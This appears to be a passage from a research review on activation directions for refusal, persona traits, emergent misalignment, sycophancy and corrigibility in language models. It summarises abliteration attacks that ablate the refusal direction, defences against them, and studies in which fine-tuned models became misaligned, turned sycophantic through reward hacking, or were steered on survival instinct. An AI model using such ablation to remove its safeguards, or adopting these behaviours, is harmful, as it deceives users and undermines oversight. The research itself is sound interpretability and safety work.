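Difference-in-means always returns a direction, and that direction also reflects unrelated variation in the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares the mean difference between refusals and wrong answers with the direction of a trained probe. The two axes along which activations varied most accounted for 96% of the length of the mean difference, but only 47% of that of the probe direction. The probe relies less on axes where the groups spread widely, and separates individual cases better. If the same few axes account for most of the variation in a model's activations generally, mean differences for unrelated dispositions could look simple, and perhaps similar, for that reason alone.

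Steering can also hide structure. In the same study, steering wrong answers along the probe direction activated SAE latents in a pattern like that of real refusals. Steering along a single latent's direction produced a different pattern, dominated by the refusal's opening, but the model's behaviour was indistinguishable in the two cases. A refusal rate is a single number, so very different interventions can seem to control the same thing, as with the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

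The search method can't fully explain why researchers found a single refusal direction, because the original ablation experiment would probably have failed if each kind of harmful request depended on its own unrelated direction. But if the method contributes a lot, researchers will find a direction for almost any disposition they study, even one with several mechanisms. Those directions should change noticeably with different prompts, and ablating them should often fail to remove the behavior. A growing list of published directions is therefore weak evidence that trained dispositions are simple.

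### Refusals with different wording

The most direct way to test the effect of shared openings is to change them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned the base versions of four models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest contains harmless questions that look harmful, and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

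| Form of the safety answers in training | XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 2% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 3% |
| One of 15 different statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 2% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% |

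A model can therefore learn to withhold harmful help without learning a standard refusal, and it then makes fewer mistakes on harmless questions. However, safety was slightly worse on another test, where the model answered 6% of harmful requests with the rationale alone, up from 2%.

The words "Thank you for asking!" have nothing to do with refusing, so the result for them suggests that a fixed opening does harm just by being fixed. This fits the idealised training step, in which every harmful example strengthens the same link, and a harmless question that shares words with those examples is partly affected too. But varying the opening did not remove the problem. The model trained on 15 different statements still answered fewer harmless questions than the one trained on rationales alone.

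Another experiment tied the effect to particular words. Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, and trained on rationales otherwise. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When it was "steal", the model answered 52% of harmless "steal" questions, down from 64%. The result for "money" is weaker evidence, because the share answered fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% when the statement accompanied any of the other four words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* similarly found that models were more likely to reject harmless queries that were closer in meaning to cues from harmful training prompts.

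The model was also more certain of its first token on harmful and seemingly harmful prompts when its training data included refusal statements. These experiments show that uniform openings affect behaviour, but their main measurements do not include a refusal direction. They leave open whether a model trained on rationales alone has a weaker direction, several directions, or one that ablation can suppress just as easily.

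Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, did ablate a direction after changing the form of refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models on 5,711 ordinary examples and 4,289 harmful prompts, each harmful prompt paired with a longer answer that gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. For each model, they then computed candidate directions and ablated the one that reduced refusal most while keeping the output reasonably coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that the models refused, according to a language model that classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

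| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The contrast is large, and the shared-opening explanation predicts a change of this kind. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions, but the only geometry they measured was the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 26% in the original Llama 2 (from 112.0 to 83.3) and by 18% in the retrained version (from 74.6 to 61.0). The difference between these reductions is modest compared with the difference in behaviour, and a distance between two averages can't show how many directions carry a signal.

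Where the refusal occurs in the response may matter more than how many dimensions represent it. Arditi and colleagues look for the direction at the template tokens just before the answer. An ordinary chat model starts its refusal right after those tokens, but a retrained one first writes a neutral overview and refuses several sentences later. The activations that control its refusal may appear only then, in which case the refusal could still depend on a single direction that the search missed. Computing a mean difference in activations just before the explicit refusal would test this.

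Ablation also harmed the models' other abilities more after the retraining. In the smallest Qwen model, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.9% to 59.6% before the retraining and from 59.6% to 54.4% after it. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal has become entangled with the model's general abilities. The vector may also contain information about the topic that the model needs to write its overview.

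The experiment did not include models trained on the same harmful prompts with short refusals, so some of the effect could come from the additional safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison of training methods in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In all three models, training on reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a different kind of refusal computation than supervised fine-tuning or the preference method ORPO. Architecture also affected the models' internal structure and how reliably steering worked, so the same change in training may not have the same effect in every model.

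### Learning to refuse without the direction

Refusal feature adversarial training changes the activations during training without changing the wording of refusals. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations in part of the training. They recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so that just rotating the mean difference would not be enough to avoid the removal. They also trained on ordinary conversations, without removing the direction, to preserve other abilities.

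To test the finished models, they replaced the activations' component along the direction with its average value on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had noticeably damaged performance in early experiments. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers under this intervention, averaged over three automatic classifiers.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
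|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

These models no longer needed the original mechanism to refuse most requests. Dependence on a single direction therefore results from how developers usually train refusal, and transformers don't require it. MMLU scores changed by less than one point in each model, so there was little loss of general knowledge.

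The middle column also helps fill in the comparison missing from the work by Abu Shairah and colleagues. Additional refusal training with ordinary activations made almost no difference in Llama 3, but roughly halved the share of harmful answers in Gemma. Extra training may therefore account for part of their result in some models, though probably not all of it.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the geometry of refusal after training. The retrained models may spread refusal over several directions, or they may use one direction that the difference in means no longer finds. Sample answers from Llama 3 suggest that the old direction still had some influence. Ablating it still made the retrained model open in a friendly or playful tone, as the original did, but the retrained model then refused and explained why, whereas the original gave harmful help.

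### When geometry and behaviour disagree

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds disturbances of limited size to a hidden layer and trains the model to behave well despite them. It does not specifically target the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected these disturbances to scatter the refusal signal. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with one trained by LAT and another trained with similar disturbances to its input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

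The researchers paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and split the differences into orthogonal components with a singular value decomposition. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction at every layer and counted refusals on 520 harmful prompts.

| Model | Share of variance, first component | Share of variance, second component | Refusals left after ablation |
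|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal, because two components explain about 74% of the variance instead of 54%. But most of the increase comes from the second component, so the LAT model's structure is more clearly two-dimensional as well as more compact. Some of the variance may have nothing to do with refusal, because the paired prompts concern unrelated subjects, such as a request for a script that exploits software weaknesses and a request for health tips.

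They also report that the LAT model depends more on its own refusal direction than the original does. But the difference in remaining refusals is only 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9–23.9% for the original and 13.7–20.1% for LAT). The evidence is stronger that the LAT direction is a good estimate of something the models share, because ablating it left fewer refusals in all three models than ablating directions from the other sources.

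The model with disturbed embeddings is the most informative for other dispositions. Its components look much like the original model's, but it kept nearly twice as many refusals after ablation, so the share of variance along the leading direction did not predict how much refusal depended on that direction. A similar plot for honesty or sycophancy could look one-dimensional even if the model had other ways to produce the behaviour.

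## Character traits and the Assistant persona

Researchers have also looked for directions for dispositions such as malice, flattery and politeness, using nearly the same method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. Pretraining text contains many cruel, flattering and polite speakers, so if refusal has a direction because safety training reuses existing features, these character traits should have directions too.

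### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search in 2025 with a pipeline, described in *Persona vectors*, that needs only a trait's name and a short description. The pipeline uses the description to generate questions, along with system prompts that tell the model either to show the trait or not to show it. The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second language model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the answers that show the trait and those that do not.

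The persona-vector method averages activations over all the tokens in each answer, whereas the refusal direction came from the template tokens before the answer, in a model that had not been instructed to refuse. A persona vector may therefore capture the style of an evil answer, or the instruction to be evil, as well as a tendency to give such answers.

The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information. Adding a vector is therefore enough to produce its trait. It is less clear why a vector computed from text that already shows a trait should also cause that trait. The researchers suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its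 recent expression predicts what comes next.

### Changes of character during training

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on datasets that induce these traits, sometimes indirectly. One dataset contained only wrong answers to mathematical word problems, yet training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Across datasets, the change in a trait correlated strongly with the shift in activations along its vector. A direction that the researchers found by prompting can therefore be used to decode trained traits. The correlation is weaker evidence that each vector is specific to its trait, because when three traits rise together, any one of their vectors could predict all three.

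To test whether the vectors are necessary, the researchers subtracted them after training. This reversed the changes in character but lowered scores on MMLU. Some of this drop may come from subtraction itself, since it did more damage than ablation in the refusal experiments.

Adding the unwanted vector during training worked better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fitting the training answers requires a projection of 5 onto the evil vector and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises the projection by 4. If the researchers add 4 themselves, the activations already fit the data and training doesn't need to change them. When they stop adding the vector, the projection returns to 1. Chen and colleagues give this explanation for why their method limited the change in all three traits. The method caused little or no loss on MMLU.

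The vectors also predicted what a dataset would do before any training took place. The researchers compared the dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts:

projection difference = (mean projection of the dataset's answers) − (mean projection of the model's own answers)

They applied this measure to a large set of real chatbot conversations. Training on the conversations with the largest differences increased the trait more than training on random ones, and training on those with the smallest differences usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model removed the answers that openly showed the trait, so the vectors respond to more than obvious cases. This is the best evidence that the vectors generalise beyond the prompts used to find them.

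### The Assistant Axis

Post-training makes a helpful Assistant the model's default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character lies among the others a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers discarded answers that did not fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a role vector.

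They then looked for the axes along which the role vectors vary most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 axes accounted for 70% of the variation. The leading axis had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Roles had very similar positions on it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of this axis, but at least 0.27 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

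The Assistant Axis is again a difference in means:

a = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

In the middle layer of each model, the Assistant Axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the leading axis, and the two worked equally well in interventions. The Assistant Axis is therefore not the only vector that works. The overlap is large enough that both could act through the same mechanism, like two vectors inside a concept cone.

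Steering away from the Assistant made the models adopt assigned roles more fully. When told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers when a prompt cast the model as a character willing to cause harm. Refusals rose only slightly in some models, and the models more often answered with harmless advice, so the axis does not simply duplicate the refusal direction.

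A model's position on the Assistant axis is only partly related to how harmful its answers are. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, the projection onto the axis in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, while those far from it varied widely in how often they were harmful.

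Lu and colleagues also measured the projection during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed in the Assistant's range when the user wanted help with code or writing, and fell when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. They call this persona drift. The model's position seems to depend more on the current message than on its earlier position, although the conversation so far also influences what the user writes. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous answer. The change may therefore not be the gradual slide that "drift" suggests.

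To prevent such movement, the researchers set a lower limit τ on the projection:

h → h − a·min(a·h − τ, 0)

Here a has length 1. With τ = 3, a projection of 1 rises to 3, while a projection of 5 does not change. The researchers call this activation capping. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and τ. Capping also improved the model's replies in the researchers' example conversations with distressed or deluded users.

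Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma was run on the chat model's role-play answers, its leading axes were nearly identical to the chat model's, but this shows only that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of text. Lu and colleagues got better evidence by steering two base models along the chat model's axis while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Post-training may have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model already represented.

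Lu and colleagues doubt that one direction captures the whole Assistant persona. They call the assumption of linearity "likely flawed" and suggest that the weights encode some of the persona in ways that do not appear in the activations. They did not test frontier models, mixture-of-experts models or models that reason before they answer.

### A direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave harmfully on many unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. As Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The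 insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect. The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on a wider set of 48.

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, proposed that models become emergently misaligned along a common direction. A difference-in-means vector computed from a misaligned model's activations could induce or reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that these datasets all consisted of bad advice. They tried datasets in other formats and got the following average cosine similarities.

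| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

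Rewriting advice as code was enough to change the direction. Some of the difference may be noise, because the new format also halved the rate of misalignment on average, and a difference in means is a poor estimate when the behaviour is rare. But the directions also failed an ablation test. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The comparison does not include a random direction, so it's unclear how much of the increase is specific to insecure code, but the result is still evidence against a direction that works in every misaligned model.

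Even within one model, misalignment depends less completely on a direction than refusal does. In Qwen2.5 14B, Nadaf found a subspace of several directions before any harmful training. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) likewise reports that ablating a Qwen2.5 model's own direction only reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or the directions removed may be poor estimates of the best one.

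The intervention that completely prevented misalignment in Nadaf's experiment also stopped the model from giving bad advice on the subject of its training data, so it may have kept the model from learning the task at all. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run the test that would show whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character.

The results also depend on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code and found that 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. Much of the work on emergent misalignment uses LoRA, so it may overstate how often training produces a simple shift in activations.

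Drake and Eberstadt also steered away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering with random directions caused no increase. The earlier illustration predicts this rise. If researchers subtract 4 during training, the projection starts at −3, and training has to raise it by 8, to 5, to fit the data. When the subtraction stops, the projection rises to 9. An intervention that suppresses a trait in a finished model can therefore strengthen that trait if applied during training.

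Results from sparse autoencoders are more varied. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes the model misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for such latents in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. About a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment, while random latents from the same pool almost never did. In Gemma 2 9B, three latents had large effects but produced different kinds of misalignment. One led to fantasies of world domination, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third to rhetoric about mobilising the masses. A direction averaging these latents would still change the overall rate of misaligned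 answers.

The latents that best induced misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that induced misalignment most strongly did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models. These latents were sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, like the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised only to induce refusal.

The behaviour itself may also be less stable than researchers assume when they search for its direction. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign models almost at once, but this was mostly because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The study found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

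### Prompted traits and trained traits

Most of these vectors come from models instructed to play a character, while the worry is about traits that models acquire in training. Li and colleagues argue that instructed and trained traits differ. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test question lay from the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the questions further away got less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and picked the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

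For models that were only instructed to be evil, the correlation was close to zero on average, but this average combines 0.69 in Gemma with −0.66 in Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model had almost the same correlation (−0.65) as the instructed one. The comparison also can't show that prompting and training use different directions. An evil system prompt applies equally to every question, and there is no reason for its effect to fade as questions get further from a training set that the prompted model never saw. Prompting and training could both produce evil answers through the same direction and differ only in what triggers it.

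Interventions suggest that prompted and trained traits overlap but are not the same. Chen and colleagues derived their vectors from prompting, but the vectors also tracked the effects of training. Nadaf derived a subspace by having the model read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one, so differences in the text could not contribute. That subspace was enough to cause misalignment in an untrained model, but removing it after training left almost two thirds of the misalignment in place. A trained trait may affect the output in ways that the prompted one does not.

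A shift along a persona vector does not prove that training instilled the trait. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, narrow fine-tuning moved nearly all of a model's role vectors the same way, but this also happened in a control model that stayed aligned. A better test of whether prompted and trained traits are the same would compute one vector from a model instructed to be sycophantic and another from a model trained to be sycophantic, then ablate each vector in both models. If the trait is the same, ablating a given vector should reduce sycophancy about equally in the two models.

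### Traits that models show, hide or refuse to show

A model may rarely show a trait that post-training discourages, yet still have a direction that can steer it toward that trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait, with and without steering. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from it, and as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. It counted as intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the researchers could not extract a vector.

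| Kind of trait | Qwen3 8B: natural, steerable, intractable | GPT-OSS 20B: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General character (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (and evil, with no vector) |
| Behaviour as a primary school teacher (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The models' default traits tended to be desirable. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all 6 that were natural in both models. Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models, so the models had directions for these traits despite their low baselines.

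We learn less about directions from the natural traits, because a trait that already scores 90 can't gain more than 10 points however well its vector works. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, so the gains show that steering is sufficient to raise trait scores, but not that every vector is specific to its trait. They note that a successful intervention does not mean the vector is unique.

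Traits do not act independently when a model is steered with two vectors at once. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3 8B. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. However, they added both vectors at full strength, so the combined push may simply have disrupted the model.

Evil required a different method in GPT-OSS because the model refused to produce the evil answers that the pipeline needed to average for the contrast. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a fine-tuned relative of the model that did produce such answers. In the original GPT-OSS, this vector raised the average score for evil to about 62, with a standard deviation of 44, so some answers were very evil and others hardly at all. Later layers of the safety-trained model therefore still responded to the direction,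 which the pipeline had failed to measure. In many of the remaining refusals, the model's chain of thought started towards a harmful answer and then turned back.

A trait's baseline can be low for two reasons, which a simple readout illustrates. Suppose a trait appears when

t·x − s·x > 4

where t is the trait's direction and s is the direction of a signal that opposes it. Training can suppress the trait by lowering the projection onto t, which leaves only a lower baseline, or by raising the projection onto s, which adds a direction for the suppression itself. A large enough push along t brings the trait back in both cases, so steerability does not distinguish them. Ablating s would, because it restores the trait only if s was holding it back.

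There is some evidence of a signal that opposes harmful traits, including the refusals in GPT-OSS's reasoning. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, training on subtly harmful advice raised latents for manipulation and sarcasm and lowered latents for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Adding back some of the lowered latents substantially reduced misalignment, about as much as subtracting the harmful ones did. Safety training may therefore suppress malice partly through separate directions, possibly including the refusal direction. Models do not usually refuse to flatter, so their low baseline for sycophancy may not depend on such a signal, but Zeng and colleagues did not test for one.

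## Sycophancy, honesty, acceptance of correction and hidden goals

Sycophancy, dishonesty, acceptance of correction and the pursuit of a hidden goal lack refusal's recognisable trigger and fairly uniform wording. A user can seek agreement on any subject, and a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. If refusal has a single direction because its training examples are uniform, these dispositions should be harder to capture with one vector. Their origins also differ, since developers train refusal on purpose, sycophancy seems to be a side effect of training, and researchers build models with hidden goals for experiments.

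### One method for several behaviours

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used a single method to look for refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Other papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues.

Contrastive activation addition starts from questions with two possible answers, A and B. One question about corrigibility asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers run the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The steering vector is the mean activation at the matching letters minus the mean activation at the other letters. Both runs contain the same question, so its subject cancels out. The researchers then add a multiple of the vector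 to the activations at every token after the prompt. The table shows the effects of subtracting and adding the vector. The multiple-choice figures are average probabilities of the matching answer over 50 new questions. The free-text figures are average scores from GPT-4 on a nominal scale from 1 to 10, but GPT-4 must sometimes have scored lower, because some averages are below 1.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, Llama 2 13B: subtracted, unsteered, added | Free text, Llama 2 7B: subtracted, unsteered, added |
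|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

The method shifted corrigibility as intended in both multiple-choice and free-text tests. For sycophancy, the free-text score rose, but the probability of the sycophantic answer in multiple choice did not. Refusal shifted only in multiple choice, although later researchers found that one direction controls it in free text too. A weak result from this method is therefore poor evidence that a disposition has no direction.

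The two columns come from models of different sizes, but the paper also reports a gap between multiple-choice and free-text results within the 7B model. Fine-tuning that model to choose sycophantic options lowered its free-text sycophancy score from 0.58 to 0.00, so choosing the letter of a sycophantic answer and writing one seem to be partly different behaviours.

Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. The corrigibility direction may therefore have existed before safety training, and the experiment does not show that safety training made the model corrigible. Without steering, the 13B model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The questions also test only what a model says about a proposed change, and a model could write that it consents but still resist correction in the middle of a task.

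### When steering fails

Averages over many questions can hide failures on individual ones. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the same method to 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the matching answer:

propensity = score of the matching letter − score of the other letter

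Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement with seven multiples of the vector between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results for each question. The slope is the question's steerability, which is negative if the vector pushes the answer the wrong way. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the rest a slope of −1, the average is 1, which suggests that steering works even though it pushes half the answers the wrong way. They found several datasets where the answers to nearly half of the questions moved the wrong way.

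Corrigibility was among the most steerable behaviours, and most of its questions responded to steering to a similar degree. But corrigibility questions were easier to steer when the accepting answer was B, and self-awareness questions were easier to steer when the matching answer was A. This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the answer letters when computing the vectors. Some of the measured effect on corrigibility therefore depends on the answer format.

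The vectors mostly kept working when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's message, though their effect was weaker on average. They transferred best between prompts that made the unsteered model behave similarly. This is a drawback because steering is mainly used to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B and finds that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual questions point the same way, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer are further apart along the vector. For example, if two questions have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is their mean, (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the mean (1, 0), but each has a cosine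 of only 0.32 with it, so this vector describes neither question well.

The thesis concludes that a single vector is too simple for some behaviours. Poor agreement could also come from badly written questions, or from a dataset that combines several behaviours under one name. The thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so the vector for a behaviour is not unique.

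A behaviour that is represented linearly can still respond unevenly to steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition does not account for how strongly a prompt already expresses the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears when the projection exceeds 4.5. Adding 3 to a projection of 1 gives only 4, so the behaviour does not appear, while adding 3 to a projection of 5 changes nothing because the behaviour was already present. Neither failure is evidence against a linear representation.

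### Agreement and praise

Preference training probably strengthens sycophancy without anyone intending it. Sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B rose at the DPO stage, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify sycophancy. The review attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend.

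Sycophancy covers several behaviours, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they share a mechanism in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers 6 to 18 − 12 under a neutral prompt but agrees with a user who claims the answer is 5. If the user claims the answer is 6, the model's agreement is genuine. In either case, the model might add sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant". The researchers used arithmetic and simple factual questions, kept only those that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and computed a difference in means for each behaviour.

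In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. Early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, while later ones distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout.

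This distinction may not be specific to sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated claim is true, and models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. A general agreement signal combined with a truth signal could therefore separate the two kinds.

Steering is a stronger test of independence. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points, for the targeted behaviour and for whichever other behaviour changed most.

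| Model | Direction | Change in targeted behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The design made it likely that the effects on sycophantic and genuine agreement would look selective, as they do. Before steering, Qwen agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Genuine agreement was already near its maximum, so a general push towards agreement could noticeably raise only the sycophantic kind. A general push away from agreement could noticeably lower only the genuine kind, because there was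 almost no sycophantic agreement to remove. Steering would therefore produce much the same result whether the model had one shared control for agreement or two separate ones.

A harder test used 2,451 questions based on TruthfulQA. Qwen initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could now increase or decrease sycophantic agreement. Steering along the direction for genuine agreement still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as the other behaviours, and the equivalent ratio for sycophantic agreement was 4.5. This is better evidence that the behaviours can be controlled partly separately, though the separation is much less clean.

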